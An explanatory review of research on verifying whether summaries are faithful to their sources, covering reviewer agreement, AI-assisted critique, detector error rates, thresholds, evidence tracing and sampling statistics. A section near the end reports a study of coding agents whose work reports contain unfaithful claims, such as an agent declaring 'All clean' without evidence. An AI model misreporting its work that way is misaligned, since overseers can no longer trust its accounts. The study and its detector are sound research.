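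Agreement among reviewers is better evidence that a sentence is unfaithful than that it is faithful. Three reviewers who separately reject a sentence for the same reason have probably found a real problem, whereas three who pass it may have checked it thoroughly or only skimmed it.

Two reviewers can also mark similar numbers of errors but disagree about what the errors are. In one comparison in *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked 176 and 154 errors in the same texts. The F1 score for the overlap between their markings was only 0.34, and it fell to 0.20 when a match also required the same error type. Either each of them missed many errors that the other saw, or they had different ideas of what an error is.

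Reviewers who give one verdict on a whole summary may accept it if most of it is right, instead of applying the strict rule. Zhang and colleagues suspected this, so they had five language models judge every sentence in four collections of summaries. They then compared each summary's existing label with the minimum and with the average of its sentence scores. The labels correlated better with the average than with the minimum for all five models in two collections, and for three of the five in the other two.

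The correlations were weak, at 0.24 for the average and 0.19 for the minimum in one of the clearer cases. Because the minimum is sensitive to a model's mistakes, Zhang and colleagues also had an annotator label 492 sentences, and found that the models were wrong on 10% to 29% of them, depending on the model and collection. According to a proof in their appendix, these error rates are too low to explain the pattern.

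More direct evidence comes from summaries labeled "faithful" in which all five models had flagged the same sentences. An annotator rechecked 78 of these sentences and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. Some of these errors were leftover website text, which a reader might reasonably have ignored, but others were invented details or wrong names.

### Better labels make the same detector look worse

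Subbiah and colleagues also tested automatic detectors against both the sentence reviewers' labels and the merged ones. The best detector, based on the method in *FABLES*, the study of novels, passed a summary only if GPT-4 accepted every claim in it. Of the 51 summaries it passed, 40 were faithful according to the sentence reviewers, a precision of 0.78, but only 26 were faithful according to the merged labels, a precision of 0.51.

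In the table, the figure before each arrow uses the sentence reviewers' labels and the figure after it uses the merged labels.

| Detector or reviewers | Share passed | Precision of a pass | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, claim by claim | 53% | 0.78 → 0.51 | 67.1 → 65.3 |
| GPT-4, one verdict | 71% | 0.72 → 0.43 | 63.0 → 57.8 |
| GPT-4, one verdict after reasoning | 94% | 0.67 → 0.39 | 56.3 → 52.8 |
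| Claude 3, one verdict | 95% | 0.67 → 0.40 | 57.1 → 54.2 |
| *MiniCheck* | 18% | 0.53 → 0.29 | 45.9 → 46.9 |
| Experts | 55% | 0.79 → 0.68 | 68.7 → 85.8 |

Precision fell mostly because fewer summaries were faithful than the old labels indicated. A detector that passed every summary would have had a precision of 0.64 with the old labels and 0.38 with the new ones. Claim-by-claim checking beat that baseline by about 0.14 both times, and its balanced accuracy hardly changed. It is about as good at telling faithful summaries from unfaithful ones as it seemed before, but its passes are much less reliable.

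With the old labels, this detector also looked almost as good as the experts, with a balanced accuracy of 67% against their 69%. With the merged labels, it trails them by 20 points. That gap overstates the experts' advantage, because the merged labels include every error the experts reported, so none of their flags can count as a false alarm. A fair comparison would need labels from people outside the study.

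### Giving reviewers a list of possible flaws

To measure how much their model's criticisms help people, Saunders and colleagues asked paid reviewers to read a passage and a summary that answered a question about it, then write as many criticisms of the summary as they could. Some reviewers also saw up to eight of the model's criticisms, which they could use, edit or ignore.

Reviewers who saw the suggestions wrote about 50% more criticisms. They found nothing to criticize in 22% of model-written summaries, compared with 46% for unaided reviewers.

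An earlier, smaller test varied the number of suggestions:

| Suggestions shown | Criticisms per summary | Minutes per summary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 6.27 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 5.82 |
| 8 | 1.31 | 6.26 |

With eight suggestions from a model, reviewers wrote 77% more criticisms in the same time, but many of these weren't about faithfulness. Most of the model's criticisms were about missing information, such as a summary not mentioning that a story takes place inside a video game, and others were about style or spelling. The number of criticisms about accuracy rose only modestly.

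A higher count could also mean that reviewers were accepting bad suggestions. To test this, Saunders and colleagues had people write misleading summaries, each with a flaw meant to be hard to spot, and record what the flaw was. Reviewers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without suggestions and 45% of the time with them. The people who had planted the flaws judged 73% of the unaided reviewers' criticisms valid, compared with 71% for reviewers who had suggestions. The suggestions therefore increased the number of valid criticisms from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, with little loss of quality.

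Even with help, reviewers missed more than half of the planted flaws, some of which were omissions. They had no time limit and were told to take long enough to cover every possible criticism at least 90% of the time. A clean verdict from an assisted reviewer is stronger evidence of faithfulness than one from an unaided reviewer, but neither comes close to certifying the summary.

Saunders and colleagues also tried adding quotations from the passage to each suggestion. This saved reviewers a little under a minute but didn't help them find more flaws. Simply highlighting the longest phrases that the suggestion shared with the passage saved almost as much time. The time saving fits with Ding and colleagues' observation, when they built VeriGray, that locating the relevant passages was the slowest part of the annotators' work.

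### Is a summary good if no criticism of it is valid?

Accepting a summary because a critic has no valid criticism of it is safe only if the critic misses nothing. Saunders and colleagues tested a version of this rule with a real model, using only the model's scores and no human judges. They took pairs of answers to the same question, one honest and one deliberately misleading, and measured how often each of two methods picked the honest one:

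1. **Judging by the criticisms.** The model wrote several criticisms of each answer and scored how likely each one was to be valid and helpful. The better answer was the one whose strongest criticism scored lower.
2. **Judging directly.** The same model scored how likely each answer was to contain a flaw, without saying what the flaw was.

The first method improved as the model wrote more criticisms, but it seemed to level off below the second, perhaps because the score rewarded valid complaints however trivial. A correct complaint that an honest summary leaves out a minor detail may score as high as a correct complaint that the other summary contains a false statement. A rule that considered only faithfulness, or weighed criticisms by their severity, might do better.

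The model may also have detected flaws that it couldn't explain. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might, for example, recognize the style of a writer whose answers often contain mistakes. Such a clue can make a direct verdict more accurate, but it gives a human reviewer nothing to check. The direct method worked better in this test, but a person could have verified only the criticisms.

This negative result comes from one model from 2022, tested on summaries that people could judge fairly easily without help. Saunders and colleagues note that the method might work better with larger models, or on tasks where people make systematic mistakes when they judge directly.

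### False objections with real quotations

A reviewer who accepts every plausible objection will reject faithful summaries. In one STORYSUMM story, Margaret Scott curses a man and makes his child, Hope, the vessel of the curse. The summary calls Hope a victim of the curse. GPT-4 flagged this as a possible error because Hope, the narrator, says "She cursed my father", and the reviewers agreed. But Hope also says that Margaret "cursed me to this life", so the summary is right.

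GPT-4 was bound to raise such objections because its instructions required it to name a possible error in every summary. Reviewers who saw its suggestions caught 83% of the unfaithful summaries, the highest recall of the three methods, but they also flagged 42% of the faithful ones. To use such suggestions safely, a reviewer has to look for passages that support the summary as well as the one that seems to refute it.

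How a program presents its objections may matter too. On 33 of the summaries, Subbiah and colleagues compared three kinds of help with no help. According to the merged labels, 25 of these summaries were unfaithful and eight were faithful.

| What reviewers saw | Unfaithful summaries flagged | Faithful summaries flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 12 of 25 | 0 of 8 | 74.0% |
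| One critique by Claude | 9 of 25 | 3 of 8 | 49.2% |
| One possible error, with arguments for and against it | 16 of 25 | 3 of 8 | 63.3% |
| Several possible errors | 21 of 25 | 1 of 8 | 85.8% |

Reviewers who read a single critique did worse than reviewers with no help, and about as well as chance. In one example, Claude correctly points out that a character agrees to go to rehab later than the summary claims, but then calls the mistake minor and concludes that the summary is otherwise consistent with the story. Such reassurance may discourage reviewers from looking further. However, the samples are small, and different people took part in each test. The reviewers in the last row also had an unfair advantage, because their findings helped create the merged labels.

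### What has changed since these experiments

Saunders and colleagues used a critic from 2022, and STORYSUMM relied on GPT-4. Newer models write better critiques, but they may also make errors that are harder to see. STORYSUMM provides limited evidence of this. Its older models (Davinci-3, ChatGPT and Claude 2) produced 15 summaries that the sentence reviewers labelled unfaithful, and all three reviewers rejected the same sentence in nine of them. Its newer models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3) produced 20 such summaries, and all three reviewers rejected the same sentence in only five. The two groups of models summarized different stories, which may explain part of the difference.

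Researchers who build test collections now often use language models to look for errors that people missed. Peisakhovsky and colleagues had a model propose errors and people filter them, which raised the number of known errors from 1,627 to 2,131, although the annotators couldn't settle some of the proposals. Ding and colleagues ran five models over their annotators' labels and sent a label back for review if any model disagreed with it. Neither procedure finds an error that both the people and the models overlook.

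AI can be more accurate than human reviewers at a related task, checking single AI-written sentences against the web. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), individual reviewers were right 75.1% of the time, a majority vote among them was right 80.6% of the time, and the researchers' own AI checker was right 87.7% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was lowest, it scored 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

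Accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when reviewers saw search results and quotations that the AI had found, but not its conclusions. When they also saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on it too much. But as reviewers gained experience, the evidence stopped improving their accuracy, and help that pointed towards a verdict reduced it.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also found that people relied too much on a model's answers. On questions where the model was unsure, seeing its two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right. When the model was wrong, their accuracy did not improve significantly, and they adopted its wrong answer more often than not.

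*Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the work of a person checking a summary. The researchers built a program that splits a summary into claims, labels each claim as supported, contradicted or lacking evidence, and links it to passages in the source documents. Eighteen people used it to answer questions about summaries of 60 documents. When the program arranged the documents by their relation to the summary, people answered an average of 8.6 out of ten questions correctly, compared with 6.3 when the documents were in a plain list. With the arranged documents, they also finished in about eight minutes instead of twelve and felt more confident.

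The clearest improvements were on questions about which topics and documents were relevant. Only two of the ten questions asked people to find an unfaithful claim, one contradicted and the other unsupported. Every version of the program displayed the AI's labels, so the experiment can't show whether those labels help people find errors or just make them accept the program's answer faster.

The display can also hide evidence that a reviewer needs to catch a mistake. To save space, the program collapses parts of a document that it classifies as irrelevant. If its search misses the passage that supports a claim, the program may wrongly label the claim as lacking evidence and collapse the passage too, where a reviewer is unlikely to look.

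## What errors do detectors make in practice?

Detectors miss errors and raise false alarms, and how often they do each depends heavily on how people set them up. In one 2026 test, a leading model missed 40% of unfaithful claims when asked a single open question about each text, but 13% when it judged each claim separately with a guide to common errors.

One can argue from the difference between witnesses and certificates that either mistake should be more common. A detector that flags a claim only when it finds a conflicting passage will be lenient, because it passes unsupported claims that no passage contradicts. If it instead passes a claim only when it finds a supporting passage, it will be strict, because it flags every claim whose support it overlooks.

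The asymmetry affects how well researchers can measure each kind of error. They can find false alarms by checking the summaries a detector flagged, but finding misses requires rechecking the summaries it passed.

### Errors that the labels leave out

FINAL tests how well language models can list the errors in a summary. Peisakhovsky and colleagues built it from DeFacto, a 2023 dataset in which people explained what was wrong with summaries. These explanations often left errors out, so the researchers had a model propose more, which raised the known total from 1,627 to 2,131. Of the 500 summaries that DeFacto had labelled consistent with their sources, 128 contained errors.

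Gaps like these distort scores in favour of detectors that miss the same errors as the annotators. Suppose a detector finds exactly the 1,627 errors that were known at first. Its recall is 100% with the old labels and 76% with the new ones. A better detector that finds all 2,131 errors also has 100% recall with the old labels, but its 504 additional finds count as false alarms, so it looks worse than the first detector.

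The researchers removed 181 summaries because they couldn't decide whether a proposed error was real. This left 1,121 unfaithful and 284 faithful summaries. Removing the unclear cases probably made the test easier than everyday checking, and they acknowledge that some errors may still be unlabelled.

### True additions and missing details

Peisakhovsky and colleagues tested four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an F1 score of 0.67. The researchers then sorted 150 missed errors from each model into categories. For all four models, the most common miss was a detail that is true but absent from the source. In one example, the document says that a Japanese spacecraft landed on an asteroid, and the summary adds the asteroid's name, Ryugu.

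The researchers suspected that models accept such details because they match information from training. They tested this by replacing the true details GPT-4o had missed with false ones of the same type, such as a different British city for the location of a protest. GPT-4o caught 88% of the altered versions. The source mentions neither city, so a detector that relied only on the source would treat them alike. GPT-4o might have caught some of the original errors on a second attempt, but that is unlikely to explain such a large change.

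In these cases the model judged factual correctness when it should have judged faithfulness. This error matters little to readers who only want to avoid falsehoods, but it matters more to someone who needs to know what a particular witness statement or medical record contains.

The researchers also examined 100 false alarms from each model. Two types were the most common:

- **Missed deductions.** The source implies the claim without stating it, and the model doesn't make the inference.
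- **Omissions.** The model complains that the summary leaves something out, although the prompt told it to look only at facts in the summary.

In other cases, the model missed an explicit statement, flagged a harmless change of wording, or described an error involving information that appears in neither the source nor the summary.

Some of these false alarms are much easier to dismiss than others. A reviewer can reject a complaint about an omission without opening the source, because the complaint doesn't concern any claim in the summary. To reject a false alarm caused by a missed deduction, she has to find the passages that imply the claim and make the inference herself.

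### Asking for a verdict or a list

The same four models could look lenient or strict depending on the prompt. The table gives recall on errors, then precision, meaning here the percentage of listed errors that are real.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the errors | 35 / 70 | 26 / 78 | 49 / 46 | 53 / 50 |
| List the errors, with examples to follow | 56 / 59 | 44 / 74 | 39 / 66 | 48 / 57 |
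| Reason step by step, then list the errors | 51 / 68 | 67 / 66 | 54 / 62 | 54 / 59 |
| Split the summary into facts and check each | 52 / 66 | 60 / 63 | 30 / 69 | 49 / 67 |
| Give a yes/no verdict first, then list any errors | 41 / 76 | 51 / 76 | 39 / 76 | 38 / 76 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest recall of the four models with the simplest prompt, but the highest with a prompt that included an instruction to reason first.

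Asking the model for a yes/no verdict before asking it to list errors lowered recall by 10 to 16 points, compared with having it reason and list the errors directly. If the model judges a summary faithful at the first step, it never looks for individual errors and misses any that are there. Precision rose to 76% for every model, because the first step also filtered out some faithful summaries.

Peisakhovsky and colleagues also compared yes/no verdicts with verdicts derived from the lists, where a summary counted as unfaithful if the model listed at least one error. The list-based verdicts caught more unfaithful summaries and had higher F1 scores, while the yes/no verdicts had higher precision. The researchers suggest that listing every error may make a model check more thoroughly. A model can give a yes/no verdict after considering only part of a summary.

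In another version, the researchers replaced the first step with the correct answer, so that the models saw only summaries that really contained errors. GPT-4o's recall stayed at 51%, but its precision rose from 68% to 77%. For every 100 real errors it found, it had listed about 47 false ones before the change and about 30 after it. The difference of 17, more than a third of the original false alarms, came from faithful summaries, which made up a fifth of the collection. GPT-4o thus raised more than twice as many false alarms per faithful summary as per unfaithful one. Perhaps a model that has to list errors tends to list some even when there are none.

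The researchers then told the models that each of these summaries contained errors. GPT-4o's recall rose by four points and its precision fell by seven. Gemini's and Llama's precision fell by a similar amount with almost no gain in recall, and Claude's results didn't change. So for three of the four models, the warning mostly produced more false alarms.

Some systems combine several prompts. *MEMOIR* (Anand, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that shortens the notes an AI system keeps about past conversations. Before a merged note replaces the originals, a small language model checks it with three prompts. One instructs the model to judge whether the note preserves every fact, another to work through the facts as a checklist, and the third to look for a lost fact and approve the note only if it can't find one. At least two of the three answers must be favourable.

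These prompts look for omissions by asking whether the merged note supports every claim in the originals, which reverses the usual question. In one published example, a merged note about a woman's school event and support group received two favourable answers out of three. The same model judged the same texts each time, on a setting that removes most randomness, so the difference probably came from the prompts' wording.

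The program uses a separate pair of prompts to check digests of a conversation for unfaithful claims. One digest turned a passing mention of a painting into a factual claim. The model accepted this digest under one prompt but rejected it under the other, which told it to look for fabrications. The program requires acceptance under both prompts. A single example can't show which prompt is more accurate, because a model told to look for fabrications may also reject a larger number of faithful digests.

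### Summaries on which detectors disagree

On some tests, detectors do little better than guessing. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 detectors on 660 summaries written by ten language models. Balanced accuracy ranged from 45% to 58%, while guessing would score 50%. GPT-4-Turbo did best, and GPT-4o scored 56%.

How the researchers selected the summaries explains much of this. They ran five detectors on a larger collection and kept articles for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. Suppose two detectors disagree on every summary in a test. Exactly one of them is right each time, so their accuracies average 50%, however well they do elsewhere. The same is true for the faithful and unfaithful summaries separately, so their balanced accuracies also average 50%.

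With five detectors and a looser rule, the limit is less exact, but the selection still favours cases that some of those detectors get wrong. Detectors not used in the selection, including GPT-4-Turbo and three versions of *MiniCheck*, also did badly, which suggests the cases were hard for detectors in general.

In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, on FaithBench and three other collections of summaries. Across two prompts for judging whole summaries, the model's balanced accuracy was 63% to 69% on FaithBench, 69% to 76% on one of the other collections, and 80% to 83% on the remaining two. FaithBench is therefore a useful test of difficult cases, but its results are a poor guide to how often a detector will be wrong on ordinary summaries.

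The cases were also hard for people. Bao and colleagues had 11 annotators, most of them experts in hallucination detection, work alone and then discuss their disagreements. Before the discussions, agreement was sometimes no better than chance. Bao and colleagues note that even experienced professionals can miss hallucinations.

### A judge that sees other annotated summaries

Human annotations can make a detector much more accurate. Tamber and colleagues built FaithJudge, which prompts a model to judge a FaithBench summary and includes nine other summaries of the same article in the prompt. Annotators had marked the errors in these nine, linked them to passages in the article and labelled how serious they were. With these annotations, o3-mini's balanced accuracy rose to 84%, compared with 69% for the best prompt without them.

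The table shows its verdicts by the annotators' labels.

| Annotators' label | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and unwelcome error | 322 | 74 |
| Absent from the article, but true or reasonable | 34 | 50 |
| Disputed | 38 | 29 |
| Faithful | 27 | 176 |

The 84% figure covers only the first and last rows. FaithJudge caught 81% of the clear errors and wrongly flagged 13% of the faithful summaries. It caught only 40% of the summaries whose worst error was a true or reasonable addition. The strict rule counts these as unfaithful too, and including them lowers its recall to 74%. GPT-4o had similar trouble with true additions in FINAL, but FaithJudge was also given annotations that labeled such additions benign, which may have made it more likely to pass them.

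In the first and last rows, FaithJudge's flags appear more reliable than its passes. Of its 349 flags, 92% were correct, compared with 70% of its 250 passes. This is because two-thirds of those summaries were unfaithful. If only one in ten were unfaithful and the error rates stayed the same, 40% of its flags and 98% of its passes would be correct. The asymmetry between proving a summary unfaithful and proving it faithful therefore doesn't determine which verdict is more reliable.

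At least two things could explain why the annotations help. Different models may make errors on the same parts of an article, such as a passage about two people with the same job. If an annotator has already linked an error to the passage that refutes it, the judge can reuse that passage when another summary makes the same mistake. The annotations also show how the annotators treat borderline cases, which helps the judge match their labels. Both explanations fit the finding that the judge caught more errors as the number of annotated summaries increased, while its false alarm rate rose only slightly.

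FaithJudge works only on documents that already have annotated summaries. It is designed for ranking language models on a fixed set of articles, where the annotations can be reused for each new model. On FaithBench, majority votes among three or four judge models scored about 80%, lower than o3-mini alone.

### When only a few false alarms are acceptable

Many detectors give a probability that a text is unfaithful and flag it if the probability exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but causes more false alarms. The best threshold depends on what each mistake costs. If p is the probability that a claim is unfaithful, M the cost of a miss and A the cost of a false alarm, flagging the claim is the cheaper choice when

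p × M > (1 − p) × A, or equivalently p > A / (A + M).

If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the detector should flag every claim with a probability above 10%. If a false alarm costs nine times as much as a miss, the threshold should be 90%. A hospital and a news website could therefore have good reasons to set the same detector differently. (This assumes that the probabilities are accurate, which they often aren't.)

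*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) measured how many errors detectors catch when they may wrongly flag at most 1%, 3% or 5% of faithful texts. The detectors saw a question, a passage and an answer, and judged whether the passage supported the answer, a task similar to checking a short summary. The table shows results for a version of Llama 3 8B that was trained for the task and reasoned before each verdict. Figures are percentages, and the average covers six datasets, including the four shown.

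| Dataset | False alarm rate at the usual threshold | Recall at the usual threshold | Recall at 1% false alarms | At 3% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CovidQA | 4.2 | 95.6 | 57.4 | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| PubMedQA | 11.6 | 85.0 | 20.6 | 40.8 | 59.6 |
| RAGTruth | 12.2 | 75.6 | 6.9 | 27.5 | 32.5 |
| DROP | 45.0 | 76.4 | 3.0 | 12.4 | 17.0 |
| Average of all six | 17.3 | 82.9 | 35.4 | 53.0 | 60.5 |

At the usual threshold, the detector caught 83% of the errors but also flagged 17% of the faithful answers. With false alarms limited to 1%, it caught only 35% of the errors. A limit this strict can make sense for a detector that checks claims one at a time, because false alarms add up over a long summary.

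Chegini and colleagues ran the same models with and without reasoning. Reasoning generally made the models more accurate at the usual threshold but lowered their recall when few false alarms were allowed. The researchers attribute the lower recall to overconfidence, because reasoning moves a model's probabilities towards 0 or 1 even when its verdict is wrong.

Suppose a detector flags 20 answers, of which 15 are unfaithful. If the five false alarms have probabilities of about 0.6 and the correct flags are all above 0.8, raising the threshold to 0.7 removes the false alarms and keeps every correct flag. If all 20 have a probability of 0.99, no threshold can separate them. In one of the researchers' examples, from a test of whether messages to a chatbot were safe, the probability that a harmless message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. The average probability over many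 false alarms in hallucination detection also rose steadily.

On the safety task, with false alarms limited to 1%, a trained model caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it. Hallucination detection showed the same general pattern, except on CovidQA, where the reasoning model QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of the errors with reasoning and 26.6% without. It made few false alarms on this dataset even at the usual threshold, so a strict limit reduced its recall only slightly. Averaging the scores from the two modes raised recall to 79.2%.

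In FINAL, asking models to reason first usually raised recall compared with the plainest prompt. The two results are compatible because FINAL didn't limit false alarms. Reasoning can help a detector find more errors while making it harder to tell its correct flags from its false ones. However, most of the models in *Reasoning's Razor* were fairly small, and newer models may estimate their own confidence more accurately.

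Changing the prompt can partly make up for the overconfidence. On one set of chatbot messages, telling QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised its recall at the 1% limit from 21.5% to 40.1%. Besides making the model more lenient, the instruction made its probabilities more useful for separating safe from unsafe messages.

### A current model checks work reports

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, tested detectors based on GPT-6 Astra, a leading OpenAI model. Coding agents are AI systems that write and test software, and they usually finish a task with a short report on what they did. This report is a summary whose source is the record of the agent's commands, file changes and test results.

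In one case, an agent ran a program that looks for problems in code and kept only one line of the output, which gave the number of files checked (236) and fixes applied (none). The agent reported "All clean," but the output it kept showed only that the check had run, not whether it had found problems. A later check found a formatting error.

The researchers labelled 435 reports and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 (37%). They then compared two ways of using GPT-6 Astra. In the baseline, the model received a report, could search the record, and was asked "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" In the other method, FaithDetector, the model identified the claims in the report and judged each one, quoting its evidence. It also had a guide to common types of error, which the researchers had compiled from cases where an agent admitted a mistake after a user challenged it.

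The test covered 2,356 claims. (The counts below follow from the published percentages.)

| | Open question | FaithDetector |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught | 289 of 484 (59.7%) | 421 of 484 (87.0%) |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged | 78 of 1,872 (4.2%) | 42 of 1,872 (2.2%) |
| Flags that were correct | 78.7% | 90.9% |

FaithDetector caught more errors than the baseline and raised fewer false alarms. A lower threshold alone would have caught more errors but raised more false alarms, so FaithDetector was better at telling faithful claims from unfaithful ones. In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls down, but the code had a "Load more" button. FaithDetector flagged the difference, while the baseline found no clear problem.

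The comparison doesn't show how much the guide contributed. The open question didn't require a verdict on every claim, and the researchers counted any claim the model didn't mention as passed. FaithDetector had to give explicit verdicts, which may have made it more thorough even without the guide. This is plausible given the results from FINAL, where lists of errors caught more than yes/no verdicts. Still, the open question's low recall is a useful warning, because many people would check a report this way.

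Anyone who reads one of FaithDetector's remaining false alarms can see why it disagrees with the annotators and decide which standard of evidence to apply. For example, one report claimed that installing a project's software packages had generated a file called package-lock.json. The record showed that the file didn't exist beforehand and that the installation succeeded. The annotators accepted the claim because a successful installation normally creates this file, but FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had confirmed afterwards that the file was there.

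The misses are harder to count because the recall of 87.0% covers only claims that the annotators had identified and could settle. Yang and colleagues also warn that their labels may share errors with the detector. If the reports contained another 50 unfaithful claims that both the annotators and FaithDetector overlooked, the detector's true recall would be 79%, with no change in its false alarms.

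## What can stand in for a complete check?

A reviewer can certify a summary using a list that pairs every claim with a supporting passage, without having to search the source herself. Using a random sample or a statistical threshold takes less work and can limit how common errors are across many summaries, but it can't show that a particular summary has none. Restricting a summary to quotations or simple formal statements also reduces the work by making each claim easy to check, but it limits what the summary can say.

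### A passage for every claim

Suppose an editor has council minutes that run to 300 sentences and a summary that makes 40 claims. A colleague gives her a list of the claims, each with a passage from the minutes beside it. She has to confirm four things:

1. The list covers the whole summary, including small qualifiers such as "unanimously".
2. Each passage appears in the minutes. A program can confirm this by searching for the exact words.
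3. Each passage supports its claim.
4. The rest of the minutes don't change what the passage means, for instance through a later correction.

She now reads 40 short passages instead of searching 300 sentences for each claim. Checking twice as many claims takes her twice as long, but a longer source adds little work, except where she has to look for corrections.

Programs can do the third step, but they differ in what they count as support. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five automatic checkers on the citations in AI-written answers about scientific research. On the same answers, the checkers judged anywhere from about 3% to about 18% of citations unsupported. They mostly agreed on which citations were sound but not on which to flag. Among three of the checkers, pairwise agreement on flags was only 0.27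 to 0.30, where 1 would mean that both flagged the same citations.

Some of the checkers were far too strict. On 208 human-labelled claims, GPT-4o rejected 92% of the unsupported claims but also 54% of the supported ones. AttrScore, a small model trained for this task, rejected only 10% of the supported claims but accepted 46% of the unsupported ones. An editor who relies on a program for the third step therefore needs to know how it performs on claims with known answers.

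### Tracing a claim through several summaries

A language model often summarises a long document in stages. It might summarise each chapter of a novel and then combine the chapter summaries into a summary of the book. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, describe a program that builds evidence lists for such summaries by working backwards from each claim:

1. The program numbers every sentence in the texts that the model used to write the final summary, here the chapter summaries.
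2. A language model picks the sentences that bear on the claim and returns their numbers, along with a summary of what they say. The program looks up those sentences and discards any number that doesn't exist.
3. The model judges whether this evidence fully supports the claim.
4. If it does, the program repeats the process on the chapters behind the chosen sentences. If it doesn't, the program searches the chapters behind all the chapter summaries, in case the model overlooked some support.
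5. The program stops when it has traced the evidence to the novel itself, or earlier if the claim fails a set number of times in a row.

The program looks up the sentences by number, so the model can't invent a quotation. Its summary of the evidence could still contain a mistake. The trail can also show where an error began. If a chapter summary supports a claim but the chapter doesn't, the model probably made the error when summarising that chapter.

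Metropolitansky and Larson tested the program on 734 claims from summaries of 22 books and on 560 claims from answers based on 1,479 news articles. The table compares two settings of the program with a simpler method, which searches the source for passages similar to the claim and gives them to the same model, GPT-4o. The figures are percentages and leave out the few claims for which a method's result was inconclusive.

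| Claims and method | Unfaithful claims caught | Faithful claims wrongly flagged | Flags that were correct | Passes that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, stop after one failure | 86.5 | 17.2 | 44.1 | 97.5 |
| Books, stop after three | 70.8 | 3.6 | 75.6 | 95.4 |
| Books, simple search | 69.8 | 16.7 | 39.6 | 94.6 |
| News, stop after one failure | 89.8 | 23.8 | 55.1 | 95.8 |
| News, stop after three | 55.9 | 3.3 | 84.5 | 87.1 |
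| News, simple search | 57.5 | 9.5 | 66.4 | 86.7 |

Giving each claim three chances removed most of the false alarms but let more errors through. This is probably because a longer search finds support that the model overlooked at first, but also more passages that only seem to support the claim.

Even the best figure for passes, 97.5%, is too low to certify a summary without further checks. If the program's mistakes are independent, 20 claims that pass will all be faithful only about 60% of the time. The trail is more useful as a list for a person to check. For example, the program wrongly passed a claim that NATO and its member states had supplied weapons to Ukraine, although the evidence mentioned only member states. A reader who sees the claim beside its evidence can catch this mistake.

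A short passage can also leave out text that supports a claim. The program flagged a correct claim that Nike's clothing sales in North America had fallen, because it selected the sentence about the fall but not the heading "North America" several lines above.

With GPT-4o, the program cost between $0.90 and $2.12 per claim, depending on the setting and the source. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it cost between $0.09 and $0.14. Human annotation cost $1.65 per claim for books and $2.41 for news.

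### What a random sample shows

If one of a summary's 40 claims is wrong, a reviewer who checks ten at random will miss it 75% of the time. To bring that down to 5%, she would have to check 38.

Random checks are more useful for a large collection. Suppose a news website has published thousands of summaries, and a reviewer checks 60 claims drawn at random from all of them and finds no errors. If a share p of the claims is wrong, the probability of finding no errors is (1 − p)⁶⁰. For p = 5%, this is 4.6%, so she can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 5%.

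Statisticians call the general version the *rule of three*. After n checks without an error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. The 3 appears because (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn) when p is small, and e^(−3) is about 5%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 clean checks, and 0.1% takes 3,000. If the reviewer finds one error among her 60 claims, the limit rises to about 8%.

An upper limit of 5% still allows 500 errors in 10,000 claims. The limit also applies to claims rather than summaries. If 5% of claims are wrong and the errors are independent, 64% of 20-claim summaries contain at least one error. To show that at most about 5% of summaries are unfaithful, the reviewer would need to draw 60 summaries at random, check all 1,200 of their claims and find no errors.

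She also can't save time by taking all 60 claims from three summaries, because errors may cluster in a few summaries that she didn't pick. The calculation assumes that she notices every error in her sample. If she notices only 70% of them, the limit after 60 clean checks is about 7%.

### Deleting claims below a threshold

A statistical method called *conformal factuality* removes doubtful claims until the remaining ones are all correct with a chosen probability. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) introduced it in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* for answers from language models, but their proof works with any reference text, including the document being summarized.

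Suppose we want at least 90% of summaries to have every remaining claim supported, and people have labelled the claims in 19 other summaries.

1. A program splits each summary into claims and gives each claim a score, with higher scores for claims that seem more likely to be supported.
2. For each of the 19 labelled summaries, it finds the lowest safe threshold, meaning one that removes every unsupported claim. If the highest-scoring unsupported claim has a score of 0.70, the threshold must be just above 0.70.
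3. It sorts the 19 thresholds and takes the 18th smallest.
4. In each new summary, it deletes all claims that score below this threshold and joins the rest into a text.

The new summary also has a lowest safe threshold, but it is unknown. If the new summary comes from the same mix as the other 19, its threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 positions when all 20 thresholds are sorted. The probability is 18/20 that it is no higher than the threshold from step 3, in which case step 4 removes every unsupported claim. In general, with n labelled summaries and an allowed failure rate of α, the program uses the threshold at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

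This works even if the scores are inaccurate; the program just has to delete more claims. If the splitter loses a claim, it won't appear in the final text, which contains only the claims that were kept. The proof assumes that the labels are right and that the program doesn't add or change any claims when it joins the remaining ones.

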